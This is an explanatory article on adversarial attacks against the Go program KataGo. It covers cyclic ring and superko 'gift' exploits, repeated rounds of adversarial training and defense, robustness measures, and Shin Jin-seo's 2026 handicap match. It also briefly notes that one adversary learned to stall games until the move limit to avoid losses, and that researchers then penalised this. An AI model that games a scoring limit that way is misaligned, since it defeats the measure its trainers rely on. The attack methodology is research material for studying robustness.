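Wu began to repair KataGo within weeks of the cyclic attack's publication. Since December 2022, some of KataGo's self-play games have started from positions he wrote by hand, in which a ring is already under attack. KataGo plays both sides from there, so its training data includes games in which rings die. Tseng and colleagues call this positional adversarial training. These games made up 0.08 percent of the total at first, and their share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring.

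The defense made up a very small part of KataGo's training. By Tseng and colleagues' estimates, the training run used the equivalent of about 10,400 days on one V100 GPU between the last network trained without ring positions and the network of December 2023. If a game from a ring position takes about as much compute as any other, the defense used only a few dozen of those days.

Training on the attack still had an early effect. In *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, a poster who was apparently Wu reported that KataGo now needed only about 5,000 playouts to correct itself in positions where it had previously needed millions or had never corrected itself. It still had trouble when the ring had many liberties left. The poster also published positions for testing Go programs. In one group, every ring should live, so KataGo's forecasts should have been above 90 percent, but they varied widely.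 Many had dropped partway through the training, apparently because the network had learned to expect rings to die even when they should live.

KataGo's May 2023 network won 1,882 of 2,000 games (94 percent) against the original adversary without any search, according to *Early adversarial training*, a page on the research project's website. The December 2023 network never lost to that adversary.

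### Adversaries that adapted

Wang and colleagues responded by fine-tuning the adversary against the May 2023 network for another 168 million training steps. The adversary then won 188 of 400 games (47 percent) against a victim with 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits, it won 7 of 40 (17.5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 7 to 33 percent). It still captured rings, but it now built them in the middle of one side of the board rather than in a corner.

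The December 2023 network had received about three times as much training on ring positions. To attack it, Tseng and colleagues fine-tuned the adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days over several months, periodically switching its opponent to KataGo's latest network. The resulting adversary, called continuous-adversary, won 65 percent of its games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. Its inner group almost always had the same shape, whereas the original adversary's had varied. The researchers suspect that the adversary had to specialise because the defense had left fewer attacks that worked.

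In February 2024, Wu added positions from continuous-adversary's games to KataGo's training. By May, the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues then fine-tuned the adversary from May 2023 against the new network for only 293 GPU-days. They named the result big-adversary after its large, oblong rings. It won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536, although it had never faced more than 1,024 visits in training. Its win rate was still rising when the researchers stopped training it.

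### The gift attack

All of these adversaries descended from the finished cyclic adversary. To look for a different attack, the researchers also started from an early version of it, which could beat the 2022 network without search but did not yet use rings. They fine-tuned this version against the December 2023 network. The resulting gift-adversary won 91 percent of games at 512 visits with a trick that involves no ring.

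During training, the adversary learned to avoid losing by dragging games out with long ko fights until they reached the training run's limit of 900 moves, where the computer scored the unfinished position. At one point, 59 percent of games ended this way. Tseng and colleagues began to count such games as losses, and later as worse than losses, and the adversary stopped prolonging them.

The trick exploits the rule against repeating a whole-board position. In this invented sketch of a corner, KataGo is Black (X), the adversary is White (O), and a and b are empty points.

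```
  . O a X b X
  O O O O X X
  X X X X X .
```

White's group is dead. It has one eye in the corner and cannot make another. A white stone at b would have no liberties and capture nothing, and a white stone at a would leave the group with only the corner point as a liberty, so Black could play there and capture everything. Black can leave the position alone. But suppose Black plays at a:

1. Black now has two connected stones there, and their only liberty is b.
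2. White plays at b and captures both.
3. Black would like to retake the stone at b by playing on the point between a and b. This would recreate the position in the sketch, so positional superko forbids it, and Black must play elsewhere.
4. White plays on the point between a and b. Point a is now a second eye, and the group is alive.

Go players call this sending two and returning one. Black gains nothing by it, and wouldn't even if the recapture were legal. Black can still escape if the move in step 3 is a threat White must answer, because the board has then changed and the recapture no longer repeats a position.

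*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a typical game. KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent by move 24. The adversary later invaded KataGo's territory with stones that should have died. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, when the offer was harmless, and kept making such offers. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, which meant that another offer there would save the whole group. KataGo made that offer at move 344 and could not retake, and the adversary had its second eye by move 347. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the left side at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

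KataGo had trained under superko rules, and its input marks moves that superko makes illegal. Wu looked at the network's direct output in such positions and found that its forecasts stayed the same when he changed the superko setting. They should have changed, because situational superko, a common alternative, also considers whose turn it is and would allow Black to retake in the sketch.

Wu's best guess is that the network has overgeneralised. The version of the superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9 percent of positions, and shapes like this one come up fairly often in real games where a different order of moves makes the gift harmless. If Black's first stone in the sketch had been at a, with the point next to it still empty, adding a second stone there would have been the right move. White would take both, Black would retake one, and White would stay dead. The recapture would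 be legal because it would leave the black stone on a different point from before. Once Black has two stones there, the board looks the same in both cases, and whether Black may retake depends on the earlier moves.

The error covers only two or three moves, so search corrects it more easily than a misjudged ring, and the attack weakens quickly above 1,024 visits. Training also helped. After Wu added positions from these games to KataGo's training data, gift-adversary lost all 200 test games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits. Older KataGo networks misjudge the same positions, according to Wu, but gift-adversary does poorly against them, probably because it had learned to lead only its own victim into those positions.

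### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Wu's positions came from known attacks. Tseng and colleagues therefore tried iterated adversarial training, which alternates between training the victim and training the adversary so that new attacks keep appearing. They also gave the defense a much larger share of the training than Wu had.

Training began with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim trained against a frozen copy of the latest adversary until its win rate levelled off. Then the victim was frozen and the adversary trained against it. The victim played 18 percent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary Go. In games against the adversary, it learned only from its own moves, so these games supplied about 10 percent of the moves it learned from. In preliminary tests, doubling this proportion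 often made the victim much weaker at normal Go, and halving it made the victim slower to learn the defense.

Each victim soon won more than 95 percent of games at 256 visits against the adversary it was training on. It also beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, whose games were still in its training data. But it rarely reached 100 percent, and with 16 visits or fewer it still lost a noticeable share of games to an opponent that plays very poor Go.

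The adversaries all used rings but built them differently. The first put a small living group inside the ring, and the second put a very large one there. From the fourth to the sixth round, the adversary marked out its own territory and let the victim invade, so that the victim itself cut off the inner group. The next two adversaries built kos into the inner group, and the ninth used a diamond of four stones. For a human, these are all the same problem, solved by capturing the inner group in time.

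The ninth adversary tested the finished defense, because no victim ever trained against it. It won 59 percent of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. The final victim could beat the original adversary and the next eight, all of which it had trained against, but it still often lost to the ninth.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate victims, as an outside attacker might. Both learned to capture rings:

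- **Atari-adversary** started from the same early version as gift-adversary. It won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.
- **Stall-adversary** started from the finished cyclic adversary. It won 91 percent at 512 visits and 5 percent at 4,096. It passes on its first few turns, and the researchers do not know why this helps.

Atari-adversary is named for leaving many of its own stones in atari. It also gets the victim to use bamboo joints, in which two pairs of stones face each other across two empty points. This connection is normally strong because if the opponent plays on one of the points, the owner can play on the other. *Iterated adversarial training*, the project's page on these games, describes one in which the victim had built a large ring with several such joints by move 102. The adversary spent more than 100 moves surrounding the ring, then threatened to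 split the joints. The victim connected each time, which is the normal response, but each connection used up one of the ring's liberties. At move 222 the victim could have saved the ring by capturing one of the many stones in atari. It made a fatal mistake instead, and the adversary captured the whole ring on the next move.

The attacks do not rely on searching more than the victim. The adversaries normally use 600 visits against a victim's 512, but Tseng and colleagues also tested atari-adversary, stall-adversary and gift-adversary with less search. The three still won between 55 and 91 percent of games with 64 visits, and between 13 and 29 percent with no search at all.

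### Win rates and compute

The table compares the attacks. In the last column, the adversary's compute includes the training of any earlier adversary it started from. The victim's compute includes all its training on ordinary Go and, for the nine-round victim, the training of the nine adversaries it practised against (the original and the eight that followed).

| Adversary | Victim | Victim's visits | Win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of the victim's |
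|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic adversary | 2022 network, undefended | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned in 2023 | May 2023 network | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| Fine-tuned in 2023 | May 2023 network | 100,000 | 17.5% | 13% |
| Gift-adversary | December 2023 network | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Continuous-adversary | December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Continuous-adversary | December 2023 network | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
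| Big-adversary | May 2024 network | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Big-adversary | May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Ninth-round adversary | Nine-round victim | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Ninth-round adversary | Nine-round victim | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Atari-adversary | Nine-round victim | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Atari-adversary | Nine-round victim | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Stall-adversary | Nine-round victim | 512 | 91% | 9% |
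| Stall-adversary | Nine-round victim | 4,096 | 5% | 9% |

The first row gives 10 percent, not the 14 percent that Wang and colleagues reported, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of KataGo's training compute.

In their introduction, Tseng and colleagues mention two higher win rates, 92 percent for a cyclic attack on the positional defense and 90 percent for one on the iterated defense. They don't give the number of visits for either. At 4,096 visits, none of their cyclic attacks on a defended KataGo network won more than 75 percent of games, so the two higher figures almost certainly describe victims that searched less.

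The last column overstates how much compute defending takes relative to attacking, because most of the victims' compute had nothing to do with defense. Over the nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Learning to stop a known attack therefore takes far less compute than finding the next attack to train on, but a defender who wants to stay ahead has to do both.

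### Why a fix covers so few rings

Wu, who gave the researchers feedback on a draft, doubts that the particular variant an adversary ends up with means much. He argues that ring fights differ in many features, each of which can change who wins, and that these features combine in an enormous number of ways. The ring can be large or small and can have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside can be alive, dead or unsettled. The ring may be racing against a group outside it, there may be kos, and there may be a second ring inside the first.

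Ordinary capturing races vary just as much, and some are hard even for professionals. But self-play produces ordinary races constantly and rings rarely, and what the network learns from ordinary races does not carry over well enough to rings. Wu thinks this leaves many separate gaps. Training an adversary uncovers one or two of them, more or less by chance, and then does not push it to find others. When further training of the network closes those gaps, the next adversary finds another.

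This account fits the nine rounds well, since the victims kept losing to small changes in the inner group. However, the defenses carried over to some extent. The first four victims got steadily better at beating continuous-adversary, which they had never played, although later victims improved no further. On the test positions in *Potential rank inflation on OGS*, many of KataGo's forecasts rose and fell together during training. The poster took this as a possible sign that the network was learning a few general ideas and not just separate cases.

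The gaps can also overlap between networks trained on different rings. The ninth-round adversary had never played the December 2023 network, but it won 66 percent of games against it at 256 visits and 36 percent at 4,096. The two victims were trained with different defenses and had different network designs. An attack would probably carry over less often if each victim had its own scattered gaps. In the other direction, continuous-adversary won only 5 percent of games against the nine-round victim.

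The same forum poster compared KataGo to an amateur who practises a certain kind of Go problem and then plays several hundred games in which it never comes up. When it does come up, in a slightly different form, the player may miss it, though they would still solve the original problem. People also learn by reviewing their games, trying other moves and asking why they lost. KataGo's training involves no such review, so it may need many more examples to learn the same lesson.

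### Did the attacks become harder?

All three defenses that Tseng and colleagues tested, including the vision transformer, still lost to newly trained adversaries. They conclude that attackers have the advantage. They chose Go partly because it should be an easy game in which to build a robust program. KataGo is far stronger than any human in ordinary play, an opponent can only make legal moves, and people can explain the cyclic attack to a novice in a few minutes.

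They judge the programs by three standards:

- **Human robustness.** Imagine an observer who knows exactly when the program is about to go wrong and can let an ordinary human player choose the move at those points. The program fails this standard if the human would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. Every defended program fails, because amateurs can save the ring virtually every time by capturing the group inside it.
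- **Training-compute robustness.** This is the least compute that anyone needs to train an adversary that wins a given share of games. Researchers can only measure an upper limit, because someone may always find a cheaper attack.
- **Inference-compute robustness.** This is how quickly the victim's results improve as it searches more. As a baseline, the researchers let each victim play a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. Against the strongest adversaries, the victim needed more search to win than it needed against its own copy.

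On the second standard, iterated training did increase the compute needed for an attack. The ninth-round adversary needed 7,337 GPU-days in total, more than three times as much as the original, and won less often. Atari-adversary won only 4 percent of games at 4,096 visits after 1,401 GPU-days, whereas the original adversary won 94 percent against the undefended network at the same setting after about 1,200. The improvement did not extend to weaker search. At 256 visits, atari-adversary was winning more than 60 percent of games after 500 GPU-days, sooner than the original had learned to beat its own victim.

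KataGo's official networks show no such trend. The three cyclic attacks on them took about 1,155, 1,098 and 293 GPU-days of new training, while their win rates at 4,096 visits rose from 47 to 65 to 75 percent. This is partly because each attack built on earlier work, and a better curriculum can save a lot of compute. Tseng and colleagues doubt that the December 2023 network was harder to exploit than its successor. They think continuous-adversary learned slowly because its curriculum was long and it happened to settle on a narrow attack that was hard to improve.

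It is also hard to say how much can be inferred about a victim when an adversary stops improving against it. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days, then quickly learned to beat the 2022 network at high visit counts. Atari-adversary and stall-adversary both levelled off. Without the ninth-round adversary, this might have looked like evidence that the final victim was safe when it searched enough.

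The defense also weakened ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the nine-round victim was rated 107 points below the 2022 network, which won 66 percent of their games. The victim's rating is still far above any human's, but the drop helps explain why Wu, who wants KataGo to play as well as possible, used so few ring positions.

### Playing the new attacks by hand

Pelrine studied records of the new attacks, then tried the attacks against the December 2023 network without computer help. He got the gift attack to work when the network played without search. Inducing the mistakes was fairly easy, but he had to keep the score close enough for them to decide the game, and some attempts failed because he was too far behind. In his successful game, he prepared three places where KataGo might offer a gift. He declined a gift at move 177 because KataGo could have answered by threatening to capture four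 stones. He accepted gifts at moves 193 and 215, and KataGo resigned soon afterwards.

His attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered a gift at a useful moment. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the attacker has to keep the rest of the board delicately balanced. The victim plays any valuable moves available elsewhere, and if there are none, it searches the local position more closely and finds the danger. A cyclic attack is simpler in this respect because it benefits whenever the victim searches elsewhere.

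Continuous-adversary was the hardest to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat KataGo once at 512 visits, and he finally succeeded by disguising the last threat. His move 277 threatened to cut off the tail of KataGo's ring, which made it a natural and valuable move in its own right. It also took away one of the ring's liberties. KataGo correctly gave up the tail, but then played elsewhere when it needed to save the ring. It made the same mistake in that position at 4,096 visits. Continuous-adversary does not seem to use this kind of double threat, so Pelrine may have missed part of how its attack works.

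The big ring was much easier, and Pelrine beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He made the inner group large, but not large enough for KataGo to invade, and gave his surrounding groups plenty of liberties. KataGo could still have saved its ring at move 232 by attacking one of those groups, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring at move 253.

These are single wins by an expert who had studied the attacks. His failed attempts show that the defense had made his task harder, since he had won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005. But he still needed only three attempts to beat a network that had trained against rings for a year, at a setting far above the superhuman threshold.

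### Defenses that remain untested

Tseng and colleagues think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained on enough different attacks. Finding attacks was the bottleneck, so they suggest looking for more efficient methods. One is latent adversarial training, in which the attacker disturbs the network's internal activations directly instead of searching for a sequence of moves that has the same effect.

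Other proposals would replace ordinary self-play. Policy-space response oracles (PSRO) keeps a population of strategies and repeatedly adds new ones trained to beat a mixture of the existing ones. A player trained this way would face opponents trained to exploit its mistakes, not just copies of itself that share them. DeepNash, which DeepMind developed for the board game Stratego, is designed more directly to find a strategy that no opponent can exploit. With either method, a player might encounter something like the cyclic attack during training and learn to stop it, but Tseng and colleagues did not try them on Go.

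They also suggest letting the victim keep learning while the adversary looks for a weakness. This would remove an important advantage the adversary had in all these experiments, where it could play thousands of games against a network that never changed. But it would be a different test, and the first person to find a weakness could still exploit it.

### KataGo's networks in 2025 and 2026

Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger and stronger series of KataGo networks that began to appear in May 2024, because they would first have had to merge a new version of KataGo into their own software. The update log on KataGo's training site has a March 2026 entry for another strong network, which a contributor trained mostly on the project's public data. An even larger network followed in April and joined the self-play run. The public data have included games from ring positions since December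 2022, so both networks were probably trained on some, but the log contains no mention of rings or any test for them.

The site's ratings would not reveal the weakness either, because they come from about two million games, all between KataGo networks, which are unlikely to attack each other's rings.

KataGo has also adopted transformers. Version 1.16.5, released on 25 May 2026, added experimental code for training them, although its playing engine could not yet run them. Newer versions followed, up to at least 1.18.1. AI Sensei, a company that sells computer analysis of Go games, announced in *Transformers are here* that KataGo had released a major new transformer design and that AI Sensei's servers were already using it. The company promises fewer misreads in complicated fights but gives no figures and does not mention rings. The earlier vision transformer lost to the cyclic attack, so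 switching to a transformer is not by itself a reason to expect resistance.

Anyone could run the new networks on the forum's test positions, and a poor result would quickly show that the weakness remains. A good result would be less informative, because the December 2023 network had also learned to handle known attacks before a new adversary beat it. A harder test is to train an adversary against a current network and let it play at high visits. No such test appears in KataGo's update log and release notes or in AI Sensei's announcement, so these sources don't establish whether the current networks resist the attack.

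## Is a program that loses this way still superhuman?

People who call KataGo superhuman usually mean that it gets better results than any human does, and a few absurd losses don't change that. Some people also expect a superhuman program to avoid every losing blunder that an ordinary player would avoid, or expect that no human or machine can find an easy way to beat it.

In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Wu says strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases". Adam Gleave, who led the research on the defenses, says his team has started calling such programs "typically superhuman".

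### What the stricter meanings require

The three standards of robustness that Tseng and colleagues applied to the defended networks make these stricter meanings precise. In the test of human robustness, an all-knowing observer decides when the program hands over to a person with "ordinary skill in the art", a patent-law phrase for someone competent but not necessarily a genius. Without the observer, a club player would have to guess when to step in, and would overrule many good moves and lose, because KataGo plays most moves far better. Hindsight would make the test too easy for the person, since anyone can find the right move after seeing what the wrong one led to.

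The person must do better on purpose, which rules out lucky habits. Some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which can by chance remove stones an adversary would have used later. They will lose this protection when they learn not to waste moves. The definition also names a set of opponents. Without that limit, no program could pass the test, because one can imagine an overwhelmingly strong opponent that resigns as soon as it detects a human's help.

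KataGo fails this standard even when only lost games count. Tseng and colleagues considered also counting mistakes that lose more than about five points in games the program still wins, but they did not need this stricter version.

Training-compute robustness measures how robust a program is by the least compute needed to train a successful adversary. At the p level, the adversary must win at least a share 1 − p of the games without searching more than the victim. At the 50 percent level, this measure can't exceed the compute used to train the victim, because anyone could repeat that training and win half the games. Someone who can copy the victim's weights needs no training. Since KataGo's weights are public, the measure is only informative about attackers who limit themselves to running the network.

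The earlier results give upper limits for those attackers. The cyclic adversary was already winning most of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits when it had used 5 percent as much training compute as that network, so the network's 50 percent level is below 5 percent. For the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits, the limit from big-adversary is about 9 percent. There is no agreed pass mark, but these figures are low for a program that is supposed to be hard to exploit.

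The standards can give different results. Inference-compute robustness depends on how much extra search helps the victim. The defended networks did fairly well on this measure against gift-adversary and atari-adversary, although both adversaries make them commit blunders that a human would avoid. A network's overall score comes from the adversary against which search helps it least, so the strongest cyclic adversaries still lower these networks' overall scores.

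### One player with three ratings

A rating is the usual evidence that a program is superhuman on average. The formula for expected results also works in reverse. A player who wins a share w of the games has a lead of

400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w))

rating points. For the cyclic adversary's 97 percent against the 2022 network, this gives 400 × log₁₀(32.3), or about 604 points. At 4,096 visits the network has a rating of about 5124, so the adversary's rating would be about 5728. The human record is 3877. If the ratings were right, the best player in history would beat the adversary about once in 42,000 games. Yet it lost to Tony Wang, a novice, as *Human games* records.

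The adversary's rating varies so much with its opponents that no single number fits all its results. It won 3.5 percent of its games against ELF OpenGo, which puts it 576 points below that program. If ELF OpenGo's rating at 80,000 visits is 4395, the adversary's is 3819, close to the best human's. On KGS, where it played mostly ordinary opponents, it ranked at about 17 kyu.

This also affects how much we can infer from KataGo's own rating. Wang and colleagues say that their estimate depends critically on ratings being transitive at high levels of play. Most of the comparisons behind it are matches between programs. The assumption is reasonable when all the players are trying to play good Go in general, but it fails when one of them has prepared only for KataGo.

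An average also depends on who the opponents are. Pelrine won 14 of 15 even games against a KataGo bot. If players with his skill and knowledge of the trick made up more than about 54 percent of the bot's opponents, it would have a losing record even if it beat everybody else. Hardly any real opponents are like that, so KataGo is still superhuman on average, but this depends partly on how many people have learned the attack.

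### Why self-play was supposed to prevent this

Go is a two-player zero-sum game, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Every such game has a minimax value, the average result that a perfect player can guarantee against any opponent. A strategy that guarantees this result is part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own play. A player's exploitability is the average result of the best response to that player, minus the minimax value.

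If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each color equally often, two perfect players would average 0.5 each. The adversary won 97 percent of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, so the network's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.47, out of a maximum of 0.5. At ten million visits, the adversary won 72 percent, so the exploitability is at least 0.22.

These numbers alone don't distinguish KataGo from a human champion. Wang and colleagues point out that KataGo must have weaknesses, because perfect play is out of reach in a game as complex as Go. A perfect player would presumably beat any human champion nearly every time too, so the champion's exploitability would also be close to the maximum. The work needed to find an exploit and the skill needed to use it matter more. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have found and removed the easy exploits.

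That expectation has a basis in theory. In fictitious play, an idealised form of self-play that dates from 1951, each player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of all the opponent's past play. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that responds only to its latest version cycles endlessly from rock to paper to scissors, whereas one that responds to its whole history eventually plays each option about a third of the time on average. No opponent can exploit that mixture.

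KataGo's training differs from this in two important ways. KataGo learns from a sliding window of recent games. By the default formula that Tseng and colleagues give, the window for the 2022 network would have held about 67 million positions, a little over 2 percent of the 2.9 billion that the training run had produced. KataGo also never computes a best response to itself, because its search relies on the same network's evaluations. Even a perfect training method would still need a network able to learn the right answer.

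Tony Wang wrote in the discussion below *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that some specialists consider it textbook knowledge that naive self-play can produce exploitable players, and would not have been surprised that KataGo had a weakness. It is more surprising that a program so far above human level had a weakness simple enough for a novice to understand.

### Do circles disappear at the top?

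One theory suggested that very strong players should not end up in circles like the one that joins the adversary, KataGo and human amateurs. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), Czarnecki and colleagues proposed that the games people like to play have the shape of a spinning top. Height stands for general skill, and the width at each height stands for how much players of similar skill beat one another in circles. From the bottom up, the top widens quickly, possibly to a very large size, then narrows towards the strongest strategies. Among middling players, a style may beat one opponent and lose to another of the same strength, but near the tip the stronger player should win.

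Records of human games fit this shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) counted rock-paper-scissors cycles at each rating level in games played on the website Lichess in 2020. Cycles were most common around the ratings most players have, and rarer at higher and lower ratings. *JiangJun* (2023), a study of the Chinese board game xiangqi, found much the same in more than 10,000 online games.

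Wang and colleagues took the theory to imply that comparisons involving a program as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. Their adversary contradicts this by forming a cycle that spans different skill levels, with both a superhuman program and a player of novice rank in it.

The human data differ because the people on Lichess were presumably trying to beat whoever they met, and none had trained for a million games to beat one opponent. Circles can be rare in their games even if they are easy to create on purpose.

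A defender of the theory could also say that KataGo is still far from the tip. A perfect player can't belong to a circle, because nobody wins more than half of their games against it. Go may therefore become transitive somewhere above KataGo's level, and the attack does not rule this out. But the theory then offers little reassurance about any actual program, since a rating more than a thousand points above the best human does not show that it is close enough to the tip.

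### The dispute of 2023

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, which appeared in February 2023, argued that if strong human players can beat the strongest programs, those programs are not superhuman. The original title said that Go had been "un-solved", and commenters objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out its result under perfect play, which nobody had done for Go. The author changed the title, but the disagreement over "superhuman" remained.

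One commenter thought the claim was misleading because a KataGo-style training algorithm, rather than a person, had found the strategy, using something like 7 to 14 percent of KataGo's own training compute. The commenter compared this to querying a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times until it revealed a trick that beat him, and considered it borderline whether a person using that trick would really be the one beating Carlsen.

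The author replied that chess players already prepare with computers, and that only the result of the match counts. A person can't memorise every winning line, so the computer has to supply something general enough to remember and apply in new positions, which human trainers call a strategy. The author also expected any weakness in Carlsen's play to be one that only another top grandmaster could exploit.

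Later events support the author on one point. As far as anyone knows, discovering the attack required a large computer search, but using it does not. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, a program that no adversary had trained against, and online players worked out the method from a few published games. The commenter is right that none of this makes people better at Go than KataGo, since they still lose to it if they don't know the trick.

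Another reply is that the comparison is unfair, since a human champion who lost a large ring of stones would study the game and avoid losing the same way next time. KataGo's network stays fixed between games. Wang and colleagues make a related point about online rankings, where people can play a bot repeatedly and adjust to it while the bot stays the same.

This is true, but counting later training as adaptation doesn't help KataGo's case much, because new adversaries kept beating the retrained networks with variations that would hardly trouble a human. The reply is stronger as a criticism of the win rates, which might be far lower against a victim that learned from each loss.

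It's harder to assess the suggestion that a person would also be exploitable if researchers studied them as closely, because nobody can make a fixed copy of a champion and have it play a million games. Research on images hints that people are not immune to this kind of attack. Tseng and colleagues cite a 2023 paper that, according to its title, shows that subtle adversarial changes to images influence both human and machine perception. A small influence on perception is much less severe than a champion losing to a novice, and Tseng and colleagues treat the extent of human resistance as an open question.

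KataGo fails to save rings that amateurs save, so it falls short of the standard of human robustness whether or not a champion has some equally bad weakness that nobody has found. Such a weakness would matter only if "superhuman" means harder to exploit than a human, and whether KataGo is superhuman in that sense remains open.

### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

None of this shows how far KataGo is ahead of top professionals in ordinary Go, and they had rarely played it in public before July 2026. That month, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three official games against it in Seoul. Shin won two games to one, but he started each game with two stones already on the board.

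According to Son's *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, the two stones were worth about 18 points. Shin chose this handicap because he thought humans couldn't beat the program on even terms and that three stones would favor him. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that he had five hours per game, followed by periods of 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not compute during his turns. Korea JoongAng Daily says it could reportedly examine 26,000 variations in that time. If these variations correspond to playouts, that is about 200 times the number at which Wang and colleagues rated the 2022 network as superhuman.

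Shin lost the first game. KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to his corner stone. He thought it might have lost KataGo about a point, but it made a month of preparation useless. He kept his lead into the middle of the game. At move 103, he tried to split two white groups, and the estimated chances favored KataGo for the first time. KataGo captured five of his stones in the lower right, and he resigned after 245 moves.

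In the second game, Shin steered into a long, well-studied corner sequence. International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that it settled about a quarter of the board within 53 moves, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. At move 102 he split a large white group in the center, and he won by 4.5 points. Yangcheng Evening News identifies the opening as the Flying Dagger, which early versions of KataGo had misplayed. The reports say the sequence helped Shin by settling much of the board early, but they do not say that KataGo made mistakes in it.

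The third game was Shin's most comfortable. The Korea Times reports that he concentrated on territory, kept an estimated winning chance of at least 95 percent throughout, and won by 11.5 points.

The last column below compares each result with the 18.5-point lead that the broadcast's analysis gave Shin at the start.

| Game | Result | Moves | Points KataGo gained on Shin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo won by resignation, about 28.8 points ahead | 245 | about 47 |
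| 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 | 290 | 14 |
| 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 | 221 | 7 |

KataGo therefore outscored Shin in all three games, including the two it lost. Shin probably gave up some of those points deliberately, because a player who is ahead can concede a few to keep the position simple. Still, nothing in the match suggests that Shin would have won on even terms, and he did not claim he would.

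A two-stone handicap can offset a rating gap of more than a thousand points because Elo ratings measure how often a player wins, regardless of the margin. A player who reliably finishes ten points behind will lose almost every even game, but an 18-point start can reverse that.

The result still surprised people who had expected a wider gap. The Korea Times reports that many experts would have considered a single win a success, and that some analysts thought Shin might need six stones. The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's top Go player Shin Jin-seo becomes first pro to beat KataGo* reports that the program had never lost an unofficial game to a professional with a two-stone start, and that some professionals had lost with four stones. Shin had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with two stones. After the match, he said he still wasn't confident that he would beat KataGo consistently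 at this handicap. Three games are too few to show whether he would, since two wins out of three are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 9 to 99 percent.

Shin almost certainly won by ordinary means rather than with the cyclic attack, though only a check of the full game records could rule out a smaller ring somewhere. None of these reports mentions a captured ring, and their descriptions of his wins don't fit one. In the first game he tried to surround a whole central group but failed. In the second he cut KataGo's central group apart, whereas the attack needs the victim's stones to join up in a loop. His winning margins were also far too small. In the published sample of the adversary's wins at ten million visits, KataGo lost by at least 89.5 points.

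His match and Pelrine's games therefore measure different things. The best human in the world, playing ordinary Go, needed a two-stone head start to win two games out of three. Pelrine, an amateur using the cyclic attack, gave a KataGo bot a nine-stone head start and won. The bots and their settings differed, but no plausible difference between them would account for an eleven-stone gap.

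## What did players infer from the programs' style, and what did it predict?

By the time Shin played KataGo in 2026, professionals had been describing how Go programs play for about ten years. Their remarks concern both the programs' skill (how good their moves are) and their character (what kind of moves they tend to choose, such as risky or safe ones).

| Speaker | Program | Remark | About |
|---|---|---|---|
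| Fan Hui, European champion, on losing 5–0 in October 2015 | AlphaGo | "very strong and stable, it seems like a wall" | skill and character |
| Toby Manning, referee of that match | AlphaGo | conservative | character |
| Meng Tailing, Chinese professional, January 2016 | AlphaGo | steady, fond of solid territory, of professional strength | skill and character |
| Lee Sedol, March 2016, after losing a second game | AlphaGo | never let him get the upper hand | skill |
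| Ke Jie, January 2017 | AlphaGo Master, a later version | no human has "touched the edge of the truth of Go" | skill |
| Lee Sedol, on retiring in November 2019 | Go programs in general | "an entity that cannot be defeated" | skill |
| Shin Jin-seo, July 2026 | KataGo | "too perfect", takes no desperate risks even when behind | skill and character |

People seem to judge skill and character from different evidence. According to earlier research summarised in *The black sheep effect*, a paper on how people judge robots, people give good performances a lot of weight when judging one another's competence, because competence is hard to fake. Their judgments of warmth depend more on evidence against it, such as a lie. Beating Lee Sedol takes real skill, so the players had good grounds for their claims about the programs' skill in ordinary games. Steadiness is different from warmth, but it is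 also hard to establish from good examples, because a hundred steady moves can't prove that the next one will be steady.

Even the claims about skill were sometimes wrong. After DeepMind published the games with Fan Hui, Lee judged that AlphaGo had reached only the top amateur level and said he could give it a stone or two. He lost to it in March 2016. Lee may have judged the October 2015 version fairly, since by DeepMind's figures AlphaGo's rating had risen from 3,144 to 3,739 in the meantime, enough for the new version to give the old one three stones. AlphaGo, which Fan compared to a wall, was also less solid in fast games. He and AlphaGo played five informal games with 30 seconds per move during their October 2015 match, and Fan won two of them.

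### Where the traits come from

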